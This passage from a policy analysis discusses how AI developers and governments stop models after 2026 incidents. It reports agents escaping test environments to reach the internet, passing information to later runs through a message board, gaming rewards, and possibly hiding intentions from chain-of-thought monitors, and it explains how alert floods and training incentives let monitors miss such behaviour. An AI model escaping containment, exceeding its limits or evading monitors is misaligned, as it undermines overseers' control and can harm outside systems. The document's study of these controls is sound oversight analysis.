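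However, this test was done in hindsight, when the company's engineers already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The report does not quantify how often the same monitor would have paged staff about harmless runs in those weeks. A monitor that paged staff constantly would also have caught this incident, but they might have ignored the alert. Staff did receive an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, so the claim also depends on them following the 30-minute rule.

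Monitoring of this kind may work less well on later models. Fortune cites research, some of it by Anthropic, in which a model's chain of thought did not always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company's changes had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception.

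OpenAI's own tests of Astra were encouraging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an experiment that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the experiment measured how the models behave, while Blumenthal's concern is partly about how well anyone can check that behavior. A model could behave better on average and still be harder to catch when it misbehaves.

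### Anthropic blocks first and reviews afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left internet access open. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a separate test. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

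Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended the riskier training environments (sets of tasks, tools and rewards in which a model practises) for several weeks. The pauses were meant to give the company time to add real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

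Anthropic's new monitor checks for a model that is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or that has unexpectedly obtained internet access. If it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Under OpenAI's rule, an agent may keep working for up to 30 minutes while staff assess the alert. Stopping the task first, as Anthropic does, seems better for individual test tasks, since mistakenly ending one does almost no harm and an agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

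Blocking single tasks would work less well against a group of agents. In July, OpenAI's agents left information where agents in later runs could find it, so ending one task would not have removed the information its agent had already shared. The person who receives Anthropic's alert therefore also needs a way to halt related tasks, like the tools OpenAI is developing.

Automatic blocking is harder to use during training because it can teach a model to evade the monitor. If the model loses reward each time the monitor catches it, training can favour behaviour the monitor misses. Anthropic modified the version of blocking it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive.

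### Conditions for a restart

Neither company stopped all its work. The table lists the main pauses and what each company required, or was still waiting for, before resuming.

| Company | Activity paused | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, after smaller runs to gather evidence |
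| Anthropic | Internal cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | "Briefly" | Real-time blocking and stronger isolation |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Testers follow a set of required practices |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still on hold on 31 August | The new monitor, and for some a manual review |

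OpenAI decided separately for each workload whether it could resume, and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold in mid-August. Reviewing each workload separately is slower than restarting everything at once, but one badly protected job no longer delays all the others, and staff don't have to declare the whole cluster safe.

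Anthropic sets more specific conditions for outside testers. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and someone has to verify this before every test. The model should first try to break out of it, inside a second layer of isolation if possible, and should stop and report if it succeeds. Testers also have to state what is off limits, monitor the run live, and confirm that the task is solvable.

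OpenAI's data support the last requirement. The test behind the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents facing an impossible task were evidently much more likely to look for a way round it, so removing such tasks should make escape attempts rarer. But this can't replace isolation, because some useful tests have to be extremely hard and nobody can always tell in advance which ones are impossible.

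Restarting a model also means dealing with what it has already learned. The research model behind most of the July activity had trained during weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Repairing the internal service on 5 and 6 July did not change the habits it learned then. When Anthropic saw its Mythos Preview model gaming rewards in February, it fixed the environments and discarded the affected training. If a problem began long before anyone noticed it, a lot of training may have to be discarded, which is another reason to keep earlier checkpoints and record how staff trained each one.

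Anthropic had gone through a similar process in April, before any of the summer's incidents. It froze changes to its production training environments for about a month after finding that it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could game. Each flagged environment had to pass a new review before it could return to training. The review gave staff a definite standard to meet, although Anthropic both set the standard and decided whether they had met it.

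### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

Microsoft has tried to set rules before it has an incident of its own. On 14 September it published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. The models would also have to count any violation of the code as a failure. This second rule addresses what happened in July, when agents went beyond their permitted limits to get a better score. A model would gain nothing by cheating to complete a task if breaking a rule meant failing it.

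Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct also accepts some loss of generality, autonomy or capability for the sake of safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and had not yet used the draft in training. A revised version is meant to guide its models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models will follow it.

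Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in an essay on 10 October that companies treat any advanced model as an insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports his view that companies need a way for an authorised person to suspend or end a model's work at any moment, even halfway through a task. Nadella also says a model should not be able to give itself permissions or override its own safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026).

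These controls are the more important of the two proposals because they sit outside the model, so they would still work if training had failed to make the model accept shutdown. A cooperative model is still useful, since it won't try to disable the brake or restart itself. But neither a cooperative model nor a working brake helps with a copy that nobody has listed, which was OpenAI's problem in the last days of July. Nadella's "authorised person" also has to be a specific person who is on duty at the time and has access that works when the main systems don't.

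### False alarms and missed ones

A monitor on a large cluster can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would get about 1,010 alarms a day, 99% of them false. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 505 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 63 people.

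A second, more thorough check makes this manageable. If it removed 99% of the false alarms, about 20 would remain, and staff could check them in ten hours. This is presumably why OpenAI passes alerts through several stages and pages people only for the most serious ones. But every stage can discard a real alarm. If the second check wrongly cleared one dangerous task in ten, it would let one through every day.

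People discard real alarms too, especially when they have too many to check. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives while its staff were struggling to keep up with the flags, which left faulty environments in use for too long. The company has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake on 27 June with a single alert, so a lighter workload would not be enough without a clear definition of a false alarm.

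OpenAI's monitoring for Astra can automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised, and the company has warned that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running agents. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops without that option. A business that runs long tasks through the API should therefore save progress often and decide who will check tasks that stop overnight.

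### Commercial pressure

Pauses cost money even when no customer notices. Experts estimated for Fortune that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the July incident. The company said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost" and delays to its research, but it gave no figure.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, and in mid-August they appeared to take opposite positions on slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work only days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, which probably overlapped with the period when it was publicly insisting this. The suspension is compatible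 with Anthropic's claim, since pausing some environments needn't delay a model much. But investors, customers and governments couldn't judge that at the time because they didn't know about the suspension.

Nolan describes companies that want to look careful without losing customers to a more capable rival by slowing too much. A company that stops alone takes the whole loss and can't be sure that its competitors will also stop. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government that summer to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. OpenAI has also promised, in a published essay, to hold back further scaling on its own as needed, though the essay's author believes broader interventions are required. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called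 the summer's pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

The pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do if a stop threatened its current revenue. They affected tests, training and unreleased models, and OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. An executive who approves a two-week training pause might hesitate much longer over stopping a model that brings in millions of dollars a day. Anthropic did withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers in June, but it was complying with a government order it had argued against.

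## Government orders to stop a model or a data centre

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using export law that Congress had not written for chatbots. US and UK lawmakers have proposed powers designed for AI emergencies, and since August the European Commission has been able to remove a model from the EU market. These powers differ in who receives the order and what has to stop. None of them clearly covers a model that a company uses only internally.

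### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either one. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

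The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. US citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer within hours. An order's practical reach therefore depends partly on which users the developer's software can tell apart. Anthropic could have blocked a country or a named account much more precisely.

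The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately, without prior public consultation, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

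### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including China and Russia, and a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the military-intelligence rule an odd choice for an order that covered every foreign national. It also points to a more basic problem, which is that US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone actually releases the technology. An employee who can open the weights has received the technology, while a customer who types a question gets an answer without seeing the weights.

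Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release. The government could reply that customers can use a model's answers to train a rival model, so access eventually gives away the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions this argument because the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

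Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to call the legal framework plausible. Some outputs, such as help with building attack software, might themselves count as controlled technology. But he notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote use of US technology, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to it. The government's case therefore looks strongest for the weights, which customers never receive, and weakest for ordinary use, which Anthropic had to cut off. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

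An order limited to the weights would not have affected customers, but it would have barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the fault.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He called the result of the bypass a working cyber weapon and the order a last resort. Kessler later told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

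Anthropic's first defence was that other public models could do the same thing. By the end of June it had tested this more thoroughly. The partner's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the original report could repeat the comparison. The letter of 12 June contained no specific evidence for outsiders to check.

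On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick asking to see the technical evaluations (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had applied the same standard to other models and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law sets out for controls on emerging technology.

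If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed little danger, since attackers could use another model. The government's caution is easier to defend for the first few days. Officials had learned of a flaw in the safeguards of a very capable model that had been public for less than a week, and they couldn't yet know how serious it was. The case for caution weakened as testing went on, but the order had no end date and stayed in force for Fable 5 until 30 June.

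### How access came back

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the approved list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic promised only to restore access on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

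By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The other terms were less specific. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Testers can measure a blocking rate, but "circumstances" could mean almost anything, so Anthropic and its customers cannot predict another order.

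Anthropic also offered the government early access to new models and their safeguards, and computing capacity for joint research. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how serious a bypass is. Under the draft, severity depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others can find it. An agreed scale would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about severity. The ratings would be more credible if people outside the companies assigned them.

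### The model kept running

The June case is good evidence that a developer can cut off access to its models within hours of an order, even for a product with hundreds of millions of users. It doesn't show that a government can stop a model from running, because the order only restricted who could use the models. It did not require Anthropic to shut down running copies or lock down the weights, and there was no known inspection of the company's machines.

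Some copies of the model almost certainly kept running while access was suspended. Government testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards before access returned, which they could hardly have done without a working model. LBC reported that Anthropic declined to say whether foreign-born staff would lose access under the order. The letter of 26 June exempted them, which suggests that the ban had applied to them until then.

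Some organisations also kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model closely related to the banned ones. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that these were among the roughly 200 organisations Anthropic had chosen to test it. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the technology firms Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost it. An order that lists product names can miss an older version with many of the same abilities, so a government that wants to stop a model completely depends on the developer's model record.

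Greenberg Traurig advised businesses that had used the two models to look for hidden routes to them, such as a shorthand name in old software or an automatic fallback, and to check whether a supplier might still be sending requests to them. The firm also suggested recording when access ended and which substitute was used. Security teams were among the most affected, because they had been using the models to find flaws in their own systems. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

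### Three legal designs

The table compares a US bill, a British amendment and a power already in EU law.

| | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment NC12 | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Evidently not adopted; the government resisted a similar proposal in the Lords | Available since 2 August 2026; no known use |
| Who receives the order | A large company that offers AI models | Mainly the data-centre operator | The model's provider |
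| What must stop | Anything from one account to the whole model | A data centre, or an AI system available through it | The model's availability in the EU |
| Trigger | A listed type of incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a security or operational failure posing a catastrophic risk | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate |
| Verification | The company confirms; the government must then check | Drills beforehand; incident reporting before a restart | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model |
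| Appeal | To the Secretary, then a federal appeals court; the order stays in force | To the High Court if officials step in by force | To the EU courts |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Criminal offence for breaking the rules on preparation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Internal-only models | Unclear | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The US bill comes closest to the graded measures described earlier. The British amendment would let ministers act against a data centre as well as a model, which is useful if the developer is abroad or won't cooperate. The EU power covers a model's availability on the European market, so a provider could comply by blocking customers in Europe while leaving every copy running, even on machines in Europe that serve people elsewhere.

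### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, order a company to limit or stop a model. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

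The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a covered technology as an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A covered entity is one that operates such a technology, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, the revenue test could exempt a company whose first big model is new. A model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so it couldn't make its developer a covered entity until 2028. Large developers would probably be covered because of their older models.

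The bill would require covered companies to be able to suspend an account, end all user access, stop inference and shut the model down. It lists these separately to account for copies that keep running after users lose access. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as throttling a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an older version, but only when writing the rules. Any emergency order would still have to be proportionate.

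The government could issue an order only after an incident. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The other kinds do not require actual harm, and include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

This list probably wouldn't have covered the events of June. The worry then was that people could trick the model into helping them attack others. A model that does what its user asks isn't resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody had shown any large-scale harm. Commerce might therefore still have used export controls if Lieu's bill had been law. Lieu argues that the Fable episode shows why the bill is necessary, because Washington had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that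 offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. Verification is the most useful part of the design for a large cluster, where a developer can mistakenly report a complete stop. The bill doesn't specify how soon the check must happen or what would count as proof.

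A fine of $20 million a day may be too small to force the largest companies to comply. Anthropic had revenue of about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If stopping a model would cost more than 16% of that revenue, the company would lose less by paying the fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which is probably the stronger threat. The EU's maximum fine is higher for a company of this size, at about $1.4 billion (3% of $46 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual revenue at that pace). That equals about 70 days of the US penalty.

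As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, which gives him more influence over their agenda for the next Congress if the bill fails in this one.

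### Testing the bill against OpenAI's July incident

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Coverage has presented the bill as a response to the break-in, but the version on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so its drafters presumably didn't have this case in mind. The text also may not apply to the incident.

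It is unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as limited to systems that companies offer to third parties, which would exclude the research model behind most of the July activity. But the wording allows a wider reading, because offering a model to others is part of the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered technology depends only on the cost of the computing. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify as a covered company through its public models, and the Secretary could then argue that the bill applies to all its expensive models, including internal ones. OpenAI could respond that it is covered only for the models it sells. A court would have to decide, which would be a problem in an emergency.

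The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. An incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test of their hacking skills. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the open internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole run was a structured test, including what the agents did on the open internet.

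The Secretary could settle only the first of these doubts. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking into account a model's capabilities and how the company deploys it. A new rule could drop the third-party and revenue tests and include internal-only models. The Secretary has no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to change the testing exclusion. It could limit the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the environment the developer has approved. Developers could still provoke bad behaviour in contained tests without triggering a federal emergency.

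Even if the bill had applied, an order could not have prevented the break-in, because nobody in government knew about it in time. The bill would probably have helped later. OpenAI stopped its main model on 25 July but found another checkpoint of the same family four days later, and a government audit might have found it sooner. The company would probably not have been fined for the delay, because the bill does not penalise technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That rule is sensible for honest mistakes, as long as it doesn't make companies less eager to look for them.

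### Amendment NC12 and the British bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under the country's cybersecurity regulations. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause, NC12, to let ministers shut down a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. The campaign group Control AI backed the clause. By 3 June, 11 other MPs from several parties had signed it, but the Commons had not yet considered it.

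The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow the government to write regulations that give ministers a power to act, but would not create that power itself. Ministers could use the power if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a failure in an important network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk includes large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

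NC12 would require more preparation than the US bill. Operators of data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular exercises. The channel needs to be secure because an attacker who could fake an order could shut down a large site without breaking into it. Before restarting, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to stop it happening again. If an operator seemed likely to break these rules, officials could close the premises or turn off systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

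The clause applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model that a developer was testing privately would not be covered, even if it escaped and attacked a hospital. The site would still have to hold exercises, so it might have the equipment to stop that model even though the government had no legal power to order it to do so.

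The government did not endorse NC12, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September, calling them a "vital safety net". The government resisted again, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government has also rejected the complaint that the bill is too narrow, and that some in government did not want it to become a collection of unrelated measures.

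The government's reply is presumably based partly on geography. None of the largest AI sites described earlier is in Britain, so closing British data centres would leave most copies of a leading model running and would harm British users first. This is a good reason not to expect much from the power, but a weaker reason not to have it, because someone could still use a British site to carry out an attack. Andrea Miotti, Control AI's founder, argues for the power by saying that a country isn't sovereign over AI if it can't shut it down on its own soil.

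Ministers took a step towards covering developers in October. On 12 October the government said it would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks, including ways to identify near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection would help ministers decide whether a model is dangerous, but they would still need the developer or a foreign government to stop the model. A major vote on the bill was due on 24 November, according to *British government ‘complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

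Even without a shutdown power, the bill would make data centres an essential service, overseen by the communications regulator Ofcom, if their computing equipment is rated at 1 MW or more. The threshold is 10 MW for a data centre that a company runs solely for its own needs. The rules would also apply to foreign operators that deliver the service in the UK. A 1 MW site could run about 58 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy, and a 10 MW site about 580, assuming the 2.15 kW per chip estimated earlier for Colossus 2. The thresholds would therefore cover any large AI cluster, including a developer's private one, but a company could run hundreds of copies for its own use at a site just below 10 MW without being covered.

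Microsoft wants the bill to exclude data centres that a company operates only as infrastructure for other regulated services, such as its own cloud. It argues that the same site would otherwise face two sets of duties. Removing the overlap is reasonable, but Parliament would need to ensure that the duties for cloud services also cover the site's power, cooling and physical access, which an operator may need to control during a stop.

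### The EU's power to withdraw or recall a model

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) to limit its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Next Web reports that this power took effect on 2 August 2026. For AI systems, the Act uses "withdrawal" to mean keeping a product from new users and "recall" to mean taking it out of service for existing users. By analogy, withdrawing a model would stop new users from getting access, and recalling it would come close to cutting off access for everyone in the EU.

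An order of this kind should be easier to carry out precisely than the US order of June. Developers already offer some products only in certain countries, so they can block most European users by location without checking anyone's nationality. Some users would get around the block with software that hides their location.

It isn't known whether the Commission has used the power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about such cases, according to The Next Web. The same article describes a gap in the Act for internal models. OpenAI says it never placed the model behind the July break-in on the market, so it is unclear whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applied. The power to take a model off the market is even harder to apply in such a case.

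### Abuse and thin evidence

The June export order followed a long quarrel between the government and Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but nobody could rule that out, because the Commerce Department had published neither a standard nor its evidence.

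A power of this kind can also influence companies without being used. The president's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. When asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler told Congress that firms now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they refuse. OpenAI had already restricted access to GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

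Supporters of a statute reply that these are reasons to replace improvised orders with a legal process. Anthropic took this position on the day it complied, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models under transparent and fair rules. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, which would be based on third-party assessments and include protection against political favouritism. The Kill Switch Act would improve on the June letter by requiring the Secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, report to Congress and defend the order in court.

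The bill would leave considerable room for abuse. A model with hundreds of millions of users will probably hide an action from some monitor sooner or later, and the bill counts that as an incident even if no harm follows. A Secretary who wanted to act against a company might therefore usually have legal grounds for an order, and the main limit would be that the order must be proportionate. The bill doesn't require an outside technical assessment, and it exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. There are good security reasons for that exemption, but it makes the evidence harder for outsiders to judge.

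Review would also be slow compared with the damage a mistaken order could do. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer, so a mistaken order could stand for a week before anyone had to look at it again. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the bill treats the request as refused. Keeping the order in force during an appeal is right when a model is attacking something, because pausing the order could let the attack resume. A better safeguard, which neither the bill nor NC12 includes, would be for orders to expire automatically after a set period, such as 72 hours, unless the government publishes its reasons for continuing or shows them to a court.

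Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that Washington could use the power quickly enough to help in a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that officials were far more likely to misuse it, and that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is fair, since even OpenAI needed days to stop its own model. The duty to maintain a way of stopping a model could still help, because the developer can use it without waiting for an order. His warning about minimum standards fits the US bill better than NC12. The US bill requires a technical capability but no regular exercises, so a company could comply with a procedure that nobody has tried on a full cluster.

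### Dependent services and load moving abroad

Stopping a model can harm the services the order is meant to protect. The US bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and the option of moving essential users to an older model would reduce that risk. But users receive notice only after the order, and only where practicable, so a hospital might not learn of the stop until its software fails. The rules could require developers to identify such customers in advance and agree on a substitute with them.

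The problem is worse for an order against a whole data centre. Under the British bill, data centres would themselves be essential services, and one building may hold systems for hospitals, banks and local councils as well as the model. Governments should therefore first try an order against the AI system alone.

The work of a closed site can also move abroad. If a developer's British site shuts down, its software may send British customers' requests to machines in Ireland or the United States, so ministers would also need to order the developer to end access or ask the other government to act. Customers can also switch to another developer's model. After the June order, an attacker who wanted the help described in the disputed report could have used Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not affect.

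For countries that rent most of their AI from American companies, the more immediate worry is that a foreign government will order a stop. Some European lawmakers called the June episode proof that Washington holds a kill switch over their economies. In a survey by the software company Proton, cited by ITPro, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers for ministers but says they solve only half the problem while the country depends on foreign providers. More domestic computing would let a government keep essential services running after a foreign order, if the model weights were also in the country and the operator had the right to run them. It would also mean that the government's own stop orders could reach more copies of the models.

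## Who can stop a model when its developer owns the cluster, and when it rents

At a site the developer owns, others can stop a model only by legal force or by cutting off the electricity. At a rented site, the host can also take back its machines, but it may not know which models they are running, and it may sell a competing model of its own.

| Question | Developer owns the site | Developer rents the site |
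|---|---|---|
| Who can stop one model and leave the rest running? | The developer | The developer |
| Who can withdraw the machines? | The developer | The host |
| Who can refuse? | The developer | The developer can refuse to stop the model, and the host can refuse to withdraw the machines |
| Who knows which models are running? | The developer | The developer; the host mainly sees power use, faults and network traffic |
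| Who could warn outsiders about an unreleased model? | Employees | Employees, and the host if it notices anything |
| What might bias the decision? | Income from the model | The developer's income from the model; the host's rent, investments or rival products |

A developer that owns its cluster can stop a model faster than one that rents, because its own staff control the software, the network and the switchgear, and nobody has to call another company or check a contract. But if the chief executive decides against a stop, no hosting company can overrule the decision.

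A host that rents out whole machines usually can't read the tenant's prompts or tell which weights a machine has loaded, because the tenant runs its own software and can encrypt its data. The host could switch off 10,000 machines, but it would need the tenant's help to identify the ones running a particular model. OpenAI rents its computing, yet the known alarms about its agents in July came from OpenAI's own monitoring tool and from Hugging Face, not from a host.

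### The terms of the Colossus lease

The lease between SpaceX and Anthropic is a useful test of what a host can do, because both companies have described its terms to investors. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, reports that the original price of $1.25 billion a month covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The companies had enlarged the deal by October, and Anthropic could now pay a total of up to $120.5 billion by 2029.

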